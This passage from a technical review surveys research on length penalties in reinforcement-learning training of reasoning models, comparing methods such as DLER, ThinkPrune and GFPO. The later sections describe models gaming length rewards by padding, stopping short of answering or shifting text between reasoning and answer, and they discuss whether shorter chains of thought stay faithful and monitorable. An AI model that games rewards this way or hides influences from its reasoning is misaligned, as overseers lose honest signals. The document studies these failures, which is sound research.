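One study took responses from two reasoning models with 30 billion parameters, kept the first 90% of each chain of thought, and had the model regenerate the ending several times. On hard problems, when the original response was short and correct, only about 74% of the new endings were correct. The percentage was higher when the original correct response was longer. A reward for brevity would therefore tend to favor answers that were correct partly by luck.

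The figure shows that the checker's score of 1 overstates how good these responses are. It doesn't support Qian and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning was poor. On a question that the model usually fails, reasoning that leads to the right answer three times out of four may be one of its better attempts.

In double-rollout training, the trainer generates eight new endings for each response and uses their average score as the reward. Suppose that two of the eight endings are correct for $y_1$, all eight for $y_2$, two for $y_3$ and none for $y_4$. The rewards are then 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.375. Response $y_1$ gets a negative advantage because its reward is below the mean, even though it gave the right answer in a third of the tokens. Only responses with a positive advantage can receive a length bonus, which increases the further a response falls below the average length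 of that group, and long responses are not penalized.

With this bonus, a Nemotron model balanced accuracy and length better on three years of AIME problems than the same model trained using GRPO with Arora and Zanette's penalty, within the range that both covered. Qian and colleagues report that runs with ordinary length penalties usually drift towards short, inaccurate responses, so researchers have to select a good checkpoint early. Their own runs settled into a steady state.

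Double-rollout training was more stable but shortened responses less. None of its checkpoints averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, even when they raised the bonus to 3 per standard deviation of length saved, while GRPO with a penalty went below 15,000. They attribute this to the reliability requirement. Another reason may be that when every new ending in a group is correct, no response has a positive advantage, so none can earn the bonus. The method would then put no pressure on length where the model is most reliable, much like dynamic sampling.

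"Reliable" is also relative to the group, so on a question where the average reward is 0.2, a response whose endings succeed 40% of the time qualifies for the bonus. The extra endings roughly double the computation used to generate responses. Qian and colleagues stopped all runs at 80 steps, which is too early to rule out a late collapse, since Lee and colleagues' second correct-only run still scored 87.8% at step 400, well before it collapsed.

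## How much accuracy does shorter reasoning cost?

A length penalty can reduce a model's accuracy even if training never collapses. To measure that drop, a trainer has to train the same model at several penalty strengths and plot accuracy against length. Papers that propose a new penalty often instead compare their models with ones that others trained on different data. Nohara and colleagues ran a more controlled sweep, changing only the length-control settings.

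### A peak at intermediate length

Nohara and colleagues' sweep covered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, with a length limit of about 16,000 tokens. They compared five methods on the distilled model in mathematics: GRPO's and DAPO's divisors without a penalty, and Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, each at several strengths. On the other two models, they used only DAPO's divisor, with and without ALP. They also trained the distilled model on programming problems. All runs within a setting lasted the same number of steps.

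In many settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The distilled model showed this pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks and both programming benchmarks. The effect was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The model's best ALP run reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the run without a penalty reached 19.5% with over 12,000.

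Qwen3-1.7B was an exception on three benchmarks, where its accuracy peaked within the ALP runs but the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat that peak. The 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, was another exception. Both Qwen3 models kept improving on it as responses got longer, over the whole range of lengths. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger model. Nohara and colleagues think that even their longest responses may have been too short to reach the peak on these problems.

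The same Qwen3-4B-Base models therefore show a peak on one year's AIME and none on the next, so it is hard to generalise from ALP's 5-point gain on the 2024 exam. Each model answered every problem 64 times, so sampling noise should be only about 1 point. But each result on the curve comes from a single training run, and choosing the best of several ALP runs favours ALP.

Cutting off correct solutions doesn't explain the decline at long lengths. The tests stopped responses at 32,000 tokens, but the distilled model showed the same pattern with a limit of 64,000. Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the low accuracy at short lengths either, because the pattern remained when Nohara and colleagues compared runs after equal computing time, when the runs with short responses had completed more steps.

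### One answer or a majority vote?

To explain the decline, Nohara and colleagues looked at the distribution of sampled answers to each problem. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most frequent answer is correct. Mode leakage measures how often samples disagree with that answer. It is the average of $1 - p_q$ over all problems, where $p_q$ is the share of samples that give the most frequent answer to problem $q$.

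Mode accuracy, which is how often a model's most frequent answer is right, kept rising with reasoning length even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or fallen. Mode leakage, which is how often single samples differ from that most frequent answer, also rose at long lengths. In most settings it was high at short lengths too, because the models had not settled on any answer.

One model can be better for single answers and another for votes. Suppose, for example, that two models answer ten questions, and that all wrong answers to a question are the same.

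| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct most frequent answer | 6 | 7 |
| Share of correct samples on those questions | 90% | 70% |
| Share of correct samples on the others | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy with one sample | 58% | 55% |
| Accuracy with a vote of three | 59% | 58% |
| Accuracy with a vote of five | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy with a very large vote | 60% | 70% |

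The shorter reasoning does better here for a single answer, and the longer reasoning does better only in a majority vote of at least five responses. At the lengths in the AIME example, five long responses would use over 60,000 tokens, compared with 6,600 for one short response. A penalty tuned on single-sample accuracy may therefore be too strong for users who can run a large vote.

This account describes the decline more than it explains it. If the most frequent answer is right more often while single samples are right less often, the samples must be scattering more around right answers. Nohara and colleagues don't show why longer reasoning has this effect. One possible cause is harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

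### Filtering responses by length

Nohara and colleagues left GFPO out of the sweep after their replication failed. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which trains on only the shortest responses in a group and computes advantages only among those. If the trainer kept two responses from the running group, $y_1$, correct at 1,000 tokens, would get an advantage of +1, and $y_3$, wrong at 2,000, would get −1. The long correct $y_2$ and the truncated $y_4$ would be filtered out and get 0.

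The original experiments used Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, 100 steps of GRPO raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 72.4% and its average response from 10,900 tokens to 14,800. Shrivastava and colleagues report that GFPO removed 46% of this "length inflation" while maintaining accuracy. That is about 1,800 of the 3,900 tokens GRPO had added, or 12% of the average GRPO response. A variant that keeps the responses with the highest reward per token removed 71% of the increase, or about 19% of the average GRPO response.

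Nohara and colleagues used one of the original filter settings, yet their model's responses grew longer. They suspect the lack of a signal against long failures, but the reward may also explain the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues used a reward that already scored long correct answers lower and penalised repeated phrases, while Nohara and colleagues describe no such terms. Shrivastava and colleagues say that this reward could not contain the growth in length by itself, but the filter may still depend on it.

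### Tightening the limit in steps

The simplest way to shorten responses is to lower the length limit and score any response that exceeds it as wrong. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered the limit gradually, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, and stated it in the prompt. After each stage, they continued from the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth of its original value.

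The table gives results after all three stages, with a test limit of 32,768 tokens. The averages cover MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Starting model | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8 → 57.4 | 29.4 → 27.1 | 10,355 → 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7 → 63.2 | 40.3 → 36.5 | 5,914 → 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 → 82.4 | 78.8 → 72.5 | 8,763 → 4,494 |

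Only the first model kept its average accuracy. It had been trained on another model's responses but, unlike the other two, had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Further training could still improve it, which would offset some of the accuracy lost to shorter reasoning.

Lowering the limit in steps helped DeepScaleR, which averaged 63.2% after the three stages and 61.7% when trained at 2,000 tokens from the start. It didn't help QwQ-32B, which scored 82.4% with the stages and 82.7% without them. The accuracy losses also reflect how Hou and colleagues chose checkpoints. They picked the model with the shortest responses among those within a 10% relative drop in accuracy, which tends to select a model that has lost some accuracy. The trained models still wrote more when a problem needed it. DeepScaleR's responses to AIME problems averaged 5,301 tokens, well over the final training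 limit.

### DLER: a hard limit with a different optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *DLER* (October 2025) that the accuracy loss comes mostly from how trainers optimise the model, not from the hard length limit. They gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens and identified three problems during training.

A hard length limit makes advantages noisy because it turns many sound responses into failures, especially at the start of training. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the advantage of a rare outcome. If 15 of 16 responses are correct and one runs just over the limit, the long one gets an advantage of −3.87, almost four times the size of one in an evenly split group. Liu, Dong and colleagues also subtract the group's mean, but they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which makes the long response's advantage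 less than twice as large as one in the evenly split group. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with the batch-wise divisor it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar response length.

The model's word choices became too predictable, which limits exploration. About 1% of tokens hit the clipping bounds, and many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper bound, as in DAPO's clip-higher, let these words gain probability.

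Training had too few useful groups of responses. At the start, about half of the questions had no rewarded response among 16 attempts, mostly because all 16 were too long. Later, nearly 40% of questions had all 16 correct. Dynamic sampling replaces both kinds of question. Responses settled at about 2,000 tokens without it, although the limit was 4,000. When it was used, they shortened quickly and then grew again to use the available space.

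The full recipe combines these three changes with the hard limit. The next table shows its results with a test limit of about 32,000 tokens. The token counts are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 10,499 | 29.8 | 44.1 |
| with DLER | 2,466 | 34.4 | 48.3 |
| with difficulty-aware DLER | 2,106 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
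| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 7,747 | 55.4 | 58.2 |
| with DLER | 2,405 | 55.6 | 60.5 |
| with difficulty-aware DLER | 2,167 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 5,996 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| with DLER | 2,735 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| with DLER and weight merging | 3,237 | 66.7 | 65.4 |

DLER shortened the two distilled models' responses by 77% and 69%, with no loss of accuracy on any of the five benchmarks. The difficulty-aware version trains for another 150 steps. It lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions that the model solves in at least half of its attempts and keeps it at 4,000 for harder ones. This shortened responses by a further 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, whose accuracy on the AIME fell by 1.7 points.

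The stronger Nemotron model lost about 3 points on the AIME, even though its limit was 6,000 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to public training data that is too easy for the model. They recovered it by merging the trained weights with the original ones. They took the difference between the two, kept the largest 25% of the changes, multiplied those by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. The merged model matches the original's AIME accuracy and still writes 46% less.

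### Does the penalty or the optimiser decide the cost?

Liu, Dong and colleagues go further and claim that the choice of penalty hardly matters with a good optimiser. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DLER's recipe and four length rules: the hard limit, a cosine-shaped penalty, the maximum version of L1's reward, and Laser, a reward from another 2025 paper. Some of the resulting models gave shorter responses and others were more accurate, but none beat the rest on both. All the best combinations of length and accuracy came from models trained with the recipe, including one with Laser's reward that was more accurate than the models Laser's developers had released. The hard limit also required the least computation in training, because generation stops at the limit.

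Nohara and colleagues provide independent support with a sweep in which Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO gave qualitatively similar curves of accuracy against length when the rest of the setup stayed the same.

In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the length term altogether. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 500 steps using plain GRPO, with a correctness-only reward and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Its average response on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, compared with 4,004 for a ThinkPrune model and 4,127 for LAPO, another method for shortening reasoning. All three had about the same average accuracy, 53% to 54%. Trainers often combine a low limit with a length reward, so the limit may account for much of the shortening that papers attribute to the reward.

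With the limit alone, accuracy fluctuated and slowly fell as training continued. To see why, Wang and colleagues took the original model's responses of up to 8,000 tokens and cut them off at 4,000. About 29% of the correct ones then failed the check, most of them because they were missing only the final answer or the closing steps. Their fix leaves the reward unchanged but changes how the update treats individual steps. In failed responses, it sets the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps in which the model was most confident, which avoids penalizing sound steps when a response hits the limit. In correct responses, it does the same for the 30% of steps in which the model was least confident. With this change, average accuracy was 54.5% at 3,407 tokens.

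*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) also concludes that hard constraints work better than length penalties. It gives several problems one shared token budget, and reports that runs with an explicit penalty collapsed. But that penalty deducted the same amount of reward for every token, in right and wrong answers alike. This is the kind of penalty most likely to fail, so the comparison is little evidence against better-designed ones.

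The opposing evidence comes from experiments that change only the penalty. For example, Mu and colleagues' relative length reward shortened DeepScaleR's responses much more than a 4,096-token limit alone, which shortened them by only 7.6%. That is far less than the reduction in Wang and colleagues' run with the same starting model, perhaps partly because the two groups chose checkpoints differently. Mu and colleagues accepted at most a 1-point drop on their validation problems, while Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best trade-off between accuracy and length.

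*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares SWAP, a penalty based on each step's information gain, with cruder ways to penalise steps. Deducting the same amount for every step badly hurt accuracy on AIME problems. Spreading a fixed total deduction evenly over the steps avoided this and reached an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens, while SWAP reached the same accuracy with 3,486. Li and colleagues likewise claim that GR³ improves the whole trade-off, saving over 40% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

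*CARE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the length penalty to the stage of training for models that reason about video. The reward favours long correct answers while the model's recent pass rate is low, and short correct answers once that rate is high. Liu, Peng and colleagues report improvements in accuracy and token use. Response length rose and then fell during training.

These results don't necessarily contradict DLER's. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested only four rules on one starting model, and none of the four distinguishes useful steps from useless ones. The rules might also differ more under plain GRPO than under DLER's recipe. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel a penalty's strength, and DLER's batch-wise divisor prevents this. DLER's dynamic sampling also removes groups whose answers are all correct under the hard limit, where penalties would otherwise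 have much of their effect. A bad penalty can do harm under either method, but there is still little evidence that a sophisticated one beats a hard limit with a good optimiser.

### Results on larger models

Most of these studies use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but larger models have lost accuracy too. QwQ-32B, the largest model in the ThinkPrune tests, lost 6.3 points on the AIME. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who steer a model with a separate length estimator, tested a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 that another team had trained with a length penalty. On the 2025 AIME, the penalised model used 15% fewer tokens than the original (5,599 against 6,595) and scored 51.25% instead of 60%. Steering the original model to almost the same length, without retraining it, gave 54.17%. The steered and penalised models were tested under different protocols, so the 3-point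 gap between them means little.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for long programming tasks, trained with an effort setting and a fixed penalty per token. Reinforcement learning improved its trade-off between accuracy and length on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and accuracy kept rising with effort over a wider range than before. Because the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy. It does show that a model trained with a length penalty can still benefit from long reasoning.

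### A budget that was too small

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (October 2026) varied the soft budget beyond which reasoning tokens are penalized. They trained models that choose among listed options and give a probability for each. When a model is uncertain, it reasons for up to 4,096 tokens before deciding. The reward is the improvement in the quality of its probabilities, minus 0.0001 for every reasoning token over the budget.

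DecisionPivot, the harder of the two tests, consists of pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail, and the model must get both cases right. The other test, a held-out set, contains ordinary questions like those in training. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with token counts from the held-out set.

| Training | Held-out accuracy (%) | Held-out tokens | DecisionPivot accuracy (%) |
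|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 1,140 | 60.4 |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 74.6 | 511 | 52.9 |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 74.3 | 677 | 59.2 |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 74.8 | 722 | 59.9 |
| No length penalty | 74.5 | 1,186 | 61.7 |

The smallest budget roughly halved reasoning length on both tests. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on DecisionPivot but did not fall on the easier held-out set, so testing only on the held-out set would have missed the loss.

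The size of the penalty helps explain the loss. The quality score is 1 higher when the model is certain of the right option than when it is certain of a wrong one. Before this training, the model used about 2,100 tokens on a DecisionPivot case. The penalty for that length is almost 0.16 with a budget of 512 tokens and zero with a budget of 3,072. With the smaller budget, if the model ends up certain either way, the longer reasoning increases the total reward only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 16 percentage points.

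Removing the penalty gave the highest DecisionPivot accuracy, but traces were 40% longer and about a third were unfinished at 4,096 tokens. With the 3,072-token budget, about a tenth were unfinished. The software closes an unfinished trace and reads out an answer, which limits the loss of accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues chose the 3,072-token budget for their released models.

Even with this budget, accuracy fell by 4.2 points on long computations, those that had previously taken 2,048 to 4,095 tokens. With the smaller 2,048-token budget, it fell by 5.9 points on the same cases but rose by 2.5 points on cases that had taken fewer than 512 tokens.

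The effect also depended on how the model behaved before training. The 9-billion-parameter model had often fallen into repetitive loops and finished only 46% of its held-out traces. After training with the 3,072-token budget, it finished 94%, using about a third as many tokens, and its DecisionPivot accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. The 27-billion-parameter model already reasoned in about 300 tokens and hardly changed. A penalty can improve accuracy by stopping a model from looping, but it can also reduce accuracy if the model needs the extra tokens.

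### How tests can hide the cost

The length limit used in testing can reverse a result. Hou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measured the AIME 2024 accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B and of a ThinkPrune model trained from it with a 4,000-token limit.

| Model | Tests stop at about 8,000 tokens | Tests stop at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| ThinkPrune, 4,000-token limit | 36.0% | 37.2% |

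Shortening appears to raise accuracy by 2.3 points with the low limit, but it lowers accuracy by 3.1 points with the high one. The low limit cuts off many of the original model's solutions, as in the tests of ALP.

Comparing a model only with a weak starting point can also hide a loss of accuracy. Plain reinforcement learning with a limit of 8,192 tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from 28.8% to 36.4% on the 2024 AIME, according to Mu and colleagues, and training with progressively higher limits raised it to 40.5%. DLER raised the same model to 34.4%, less than either. A better way to measure the effect of shortening on accuracy is to compare the result with what the same training would have achieved without it. At 7 billion parameters this matters less on the AIME, because plain training left accuracy about the same.

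Easy benchmarks understate how much long reasoning improves accuracy. With shorter reasoning, QwQ-32B lost 6.3 points on the AIME but only 1.3 on MATH500, and its average loss of 3.2 points over four benchmarks obscures the larger drop on the AIME. *When2Think* (2026) tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 models on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems. Reinforcement learning without a length term made responses longer but improved accuracy only modestly. On such a test, a penalty that only reversed the lengthening would seem to have almost no effect on accuracy.

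Small benchmarks are also noisy. When Mu and colleagues ran DeepScaleR through the 2024 AIME 64 times, the best and worst scores were more than 20 points apart. Most of the studies above average over 16 or more runs, which removes much of this noise but not the bias from choosing a checkpoint on an exam that also counts toward the results. Wang and colleagues chose their checkpoint on the 2024 AIME and included that exam in their average. Their model leads LAPO by 1.25 points across the five benchmarks but by only about 0.3 when the 2024 AIME is excluded, although its responses are still shorter than LAPO's.

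Counting any correct answer among many responses can make a short-reasoning model look even better. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that DLER's 7-billion-parameter model can generate 256 responses to an AIME problem in less time than the original model takes to generate one, with a success rate 28 points higher. But the 256 responses count as a success if any one of them is right, so a user would need some way to recognise the correct one. With 16 responses each, the original model had at least one correct answer on 83.3% of problems and DLER's model on 75.2%. DLER's model needed 256 responses to reach 83.3%. These took 85 seconds instead of 221 because they ran in parallel, but at the average lengths reported they used about 830,000 tokens, compared with 210,000 for the original model's 16.

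## How do models exploit length terms, and does their reasoning stay informative?

Correctness rewards and typical length terms don't depend directly on the content of the reasoning. A model can therefore earn a length reward with text that doesn't help solve the problem, or avoid a length penalty by leaving out text that someone checking its reasoning would want to read.

### Rewards for longer output

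Some trainers have tried to lengthen reasoning, on the theory that longer attempts search more widely for a solution. In their study of R1-like models, Chen and colleagues gave each response the reward

$$\frac{|y_i|}{L_{\max}} + C_i,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length limit and $C_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the running group, $y_1$ earns 1.125, $y_2$ earns 1.375 and the short wrong answer $y_3$ earns −0.75. If truncation counts as a wrong answer, $y_4$ earns 0.

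A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one under this rule, so it looks safe. But suppose that the model is 2,000 tokens into a question and could now answer with a 30% chance of being right. The expected reward for answering is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) + 0.25 = -0.15,$$

while running on to the limit without an answer earns 0. At this point, the model does better by never answering whenever its chance of being right is below 37.5%.

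That fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who saw a fall in finished responses across their lengthening methods and discuss it as length hacking. Unfinished responses are only indirect evidence of padding, though. The one method that didn't reduce accuracy was a bonus for reasoning words. The bonus stopped growing at 20 such words and added at most 1 to the reward, which limits what a model can gain by repeating them.

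### When the model turns to guessing

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer padding, but there the length reward was added because the reasoning had been too short. The models were trained on four yes/no tasks from Netflix, such as judging whether a user's query is sensitive, with labels from human annotators. The initial reward had no length term and depended only on whether the model's label matched the annotators' label.

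When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, average response length dropped sharply after about 70 steps, which they call reasoning collapse. They attribute this to the model improving faster when it answered directly than when it reasoned first, which led training to favour quick guesses. Guessing also yields more reward on yes/no questions than on most mathematics problems.

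On the query task, the untrained model had a macro-F1 score of 0.805 with reasoning and 0.748 without it. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight.) After GRPO, the model scored 0.749, almost the same as the untrained model without reasoning. It still reasoned, but wrote about 170 tokens instead of about 300.

A token penalty can't have caused the collapse, because the reward didn't include one. GRPO's length divisor might have contributed, but Dr. GRPO, which drops it, scored only 0.758. The problem didn't affect every task or model, as Qwen improved on one of the other tasks and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on all four.

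### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

Dong and colleagues then tried three rewards to keep the model reasoning. Here, $L^*$ is a target length and $\lambda$ is the reward per token.

The simplest reward rose with length without any limit. The model produced repetitive, meaningless tokens until it reached the maximum of 8,192.

The second reward added $\lambda\min(0,\,|y_i| - L^*)$, which penalises a response for each token it falls short of the target. Response lengths settled near the target, but the extra text was coherent filler, followed by a guess.

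The third paid for length only if the label was correct:

$$R_i + \lambda\,|y_i| \ \text{ if } R_i = 1 \text{ and } |y_i| < L^*, \qquad R_i \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Query task, score | Query task, tokens | Response-quality task, score | Response-quality task, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
| GRPO, no length term | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
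| Reward for any length | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Penalty below a target | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

The last two rows show nearly the same length but very different scores, so length alone didn't produce the gain. A likely reason for the difference in scores is that the target penalty, like L1's exact reward, also applies to wrong answers, so the model learns to pad its responses to questions it can't answer.

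Under the third reward, adding 100 useless tokens to a correct response still raises its reward by $100\lambda$, as long as the response stays below the target. The whole bonus disappears at the target, so with $L^* = 1{,}000$, a correct response of 999 tokens gets a reward of $1 + 999\lambda$ and one of 1,000 tokens gets 1. Average lengths of 980 and 960 suggest that a model learned to stop just short of the target.

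The higher score is therefore the main evidence that the model uses its longer reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off at several points and forcing an answer at each, as in the studies of overthinking, would test directly whether it does. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained to give the label without reasoning. Such a model might have reached a similar score with far fewer tokens.

### Moving text between the reasoning and the answer

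Many models separate their thinking from the answer the user sees. If a reward favours length in one part or penalises it in the other, the model can move text between them.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent ran into this problem in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), where they trained base models on mathematics, science and everyday requests together. Everyday requests have no checkable answer, so a second language model scored each question-and-answer pair from −5 to 5. Such judges tend to prefer long answers. Without a length penalty, answers to these requests grew rapidly while the thinking stayed about the same length.

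They added two penalties for these requests. Let $a$ be the length of the answer, $h$ the length of the thinking and $D = a - h$. With the settings they used, the penalties are

$$P_1 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le 512 \\[2pt] -\dfrac{D - 512}{1{,}536} & \text{if } 512 < D \le 2{,}048 \\[6pt] -1 & \text{if } D > 2{,}048 \end{cases} \qquad P_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \le 1{,}024 \\[2pt] -0.00025\,a & \text{if } 1{,}024 < a \le 4{,}096 \\[2pt] -1 & \text{if } a > 4{,}096 \end{cases}$$

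and the reward includes $2(P_1 + P_2)$. $P_1$ penalises an answer that is much longer than the thinking, and $P_2$ penalises a long answer in itself.

Suppose a response has 200 tokens of thinking and 1,500 tokens of answer. It loses about 1.03 points through $P_1$ and 0.75 through $P_2$. The model can remove the first deduction by adding 800 tokens of thinking, whether or not they are useful, or remove both by moving 476 tokens from the answer into the thinking.

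The model could exploit either penalty if it were used alone. With only $P_1$, it could keep lengthening its answers by padding its thinking at the same rate, and with only $P_2$, it could write short answers without thinking. Zeng and colleagues tested the two penalties only together, so these exploits are inferred from the formulas. With both penalties, thinking and answers grew longer together, and answers were shorter than without the penalties.

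Even together, the two penalties don't prevent padding, because neither penalises long thinking. When Zeng and colleagues trained on everyday requests alone with both penalties, the thinking and the answer both began to lengthen abnormally after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around 150. Mixing in mathematics and science questions, which have checkable answers, kept the growth gradual.

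A penalty on the reasoning alone creates the opposite incentive. DeepSeek's effort setting penalizes reasoning tokens, so the model would receive a smaller penalty if it wrote the same derivation in the answer. A trainer who tracks only the length of the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model was using fewer tokens overall. Arora and Zanette's penalty covers the whole response, which removes the gain from moving text but also rewards the model for shortening the answer.

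### Why brevity might hide what an overseer needs

Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to find out why a model did something, and especially to catch misbehaviour. A chain of thought is faithful if it states the factors that actually led to the answer, and monitorable if a human or machine observer can use it to predict or detect what the model does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes tests that score a monitor on how well it predicts an agent's behaviour.

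A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still be useful to a monitor. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours option A and that it will work independently, then picks A after a weak argument. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, the chain of thought is unfaithful, but it still contains enough for a monitor to suspect that influence.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties that compress the chain of thought as one reason to expect monitorability to decline. Under such a penalty, a sentence that reveals a motive or an outside influence lowers the reward if it doesn't help the model get the right answer.

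But disclosing the use of a hint can also take fewer tokens than hiding it. For example, "The professor says A, so A" is shorter than an invented derivation of A. The effect of a length penalty on faithfulness therefore has to be measured.

### A test with planted hints

In early 2026, two researchers ran such a test over about two weeks. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on roughly 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, with the same penalty on correct answers and the same undivided advantages. At the strongest settings, Qwen3-4B's output shrank to about 15% of its original length. They saw no collapse, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME appeared to hold up, but that check used only one attempt per problem, so its standard error is about 9 points.

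They measured faithfulness on a different kind of task, 5,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with a hint towards a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. They kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which a judge model found that the reasoning used the hint as grounds for the answer.

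In both models, the faithfulness rate rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. It also rose roughly linearly as reasoning on MATH-500 got shorter. Anthropic researchers, who devised the hint test, had already found that shorter responses were more often faithful, so the penalty might have raised the rate simply by producing more short responses. To check, the two researchers applied the original Qwen model's faithfulness rate at each length to the lengths that the penalised model produced. The change in length accounted for about 41% of the increase at the strongest penalty. The other 59% came from higher faithfulness among responses of similar length, which they couldn't explain.

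The way the test selects cases could account for some of that remainder. A model sometimes changes its answer between two attempts by chance, and some of the new answers match the hinted option. The test counts these switches as unfaithful, although the hint didn't cause them. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, 20 of them by chance, and the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint in 40 of the other 80. The measured rate is 40%. A model whose answers vary less might have only 5 chance switches, which would raise the rate to 40 out of 85, or 47%, even though its reasoning still acknowledges the hint in 40 of the 80 switches the hint caused. Reporting how often each model switches when no hint is present would settle this.

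The straight-line trend probably can't continue to very short reasoning either. In every version of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness peaked at an intermediate response length and was lower for the shortest responses. A much stronger penalty could make responses shorter than that length, and a model that writes no reasoning has nowhere to disclose the hint.

### Do the results conflict?

According to the two researchers, Arora and Zanette had found that the same penalty makes reasoning less faithful. The earlier test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so it counted any mention of the hint as faithful, even if the model then said it would ignore the professor.

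The researchers applied both measures to models that Arora and Zanette trained. With the keyword measure, their results matched the earlier ones within the margin of error for all but one model. With the stricter measure, faithfulness rose with the penalty. The penalty shortens this kind of reasoning in those models. On CommonSenseQA, another multiple-choice test, the strongest penalty cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 727 tokens to 415, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.3%.

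Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option in 100 responses, mentions the hint in 60 of them and openly relies on it in 20. After training with a penalty, it mentions the hint in 45 of 100 such responses and openly relies on it in 30. The keyword measure falls from 60% to 45%, while the stricter measure rises from 20% to 30%.

| Measure | What counts as success | Effect of the length penalty |
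|---|---|---|
| Keyword mention | The reasoning contains words from the hint | Falls |
| Open reliance | The reasoning gives the hint as grounds for the answer | Rises |
| Later admission | The model says, when asked, that the hint mattered | Rises if the reasoning had mentioned the hint |
| Monitoring | An observer can predict the behaviour from the reasoning | Not measured in the hint tests |

For the third measure, the researchers showed each model its earlier response and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They phrased the question both positively and negatively, because models tend to favour one of the two replies. Even when it was shown the original model's reasoning instead of its own, the penalised model was still more likely to admit the influence, so the change isn't only in the content of the reasoning.

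The two findings therefore contradict each other less than the word "faithfulness" suggests. But the position of the hint complicates the comparison, because the rates differed considerably between positions. The researchers had to try several positions in the prompt to reproduce the earlier numbers, and their main test put the hint in the middle of the question.

For monitoring, the fall in mentions may matter more than the rise in open reliance, because a passing reference to the professor would be enough to prompt a closer look, even if the model claims to ignore it. To show that penalised models are at least as monitorable, a study would need to give a monitor the reasoning and measure how well it identifies the answers that the hint changed. The study would also need to test larger models, since the largest here had 8 billion parameters.

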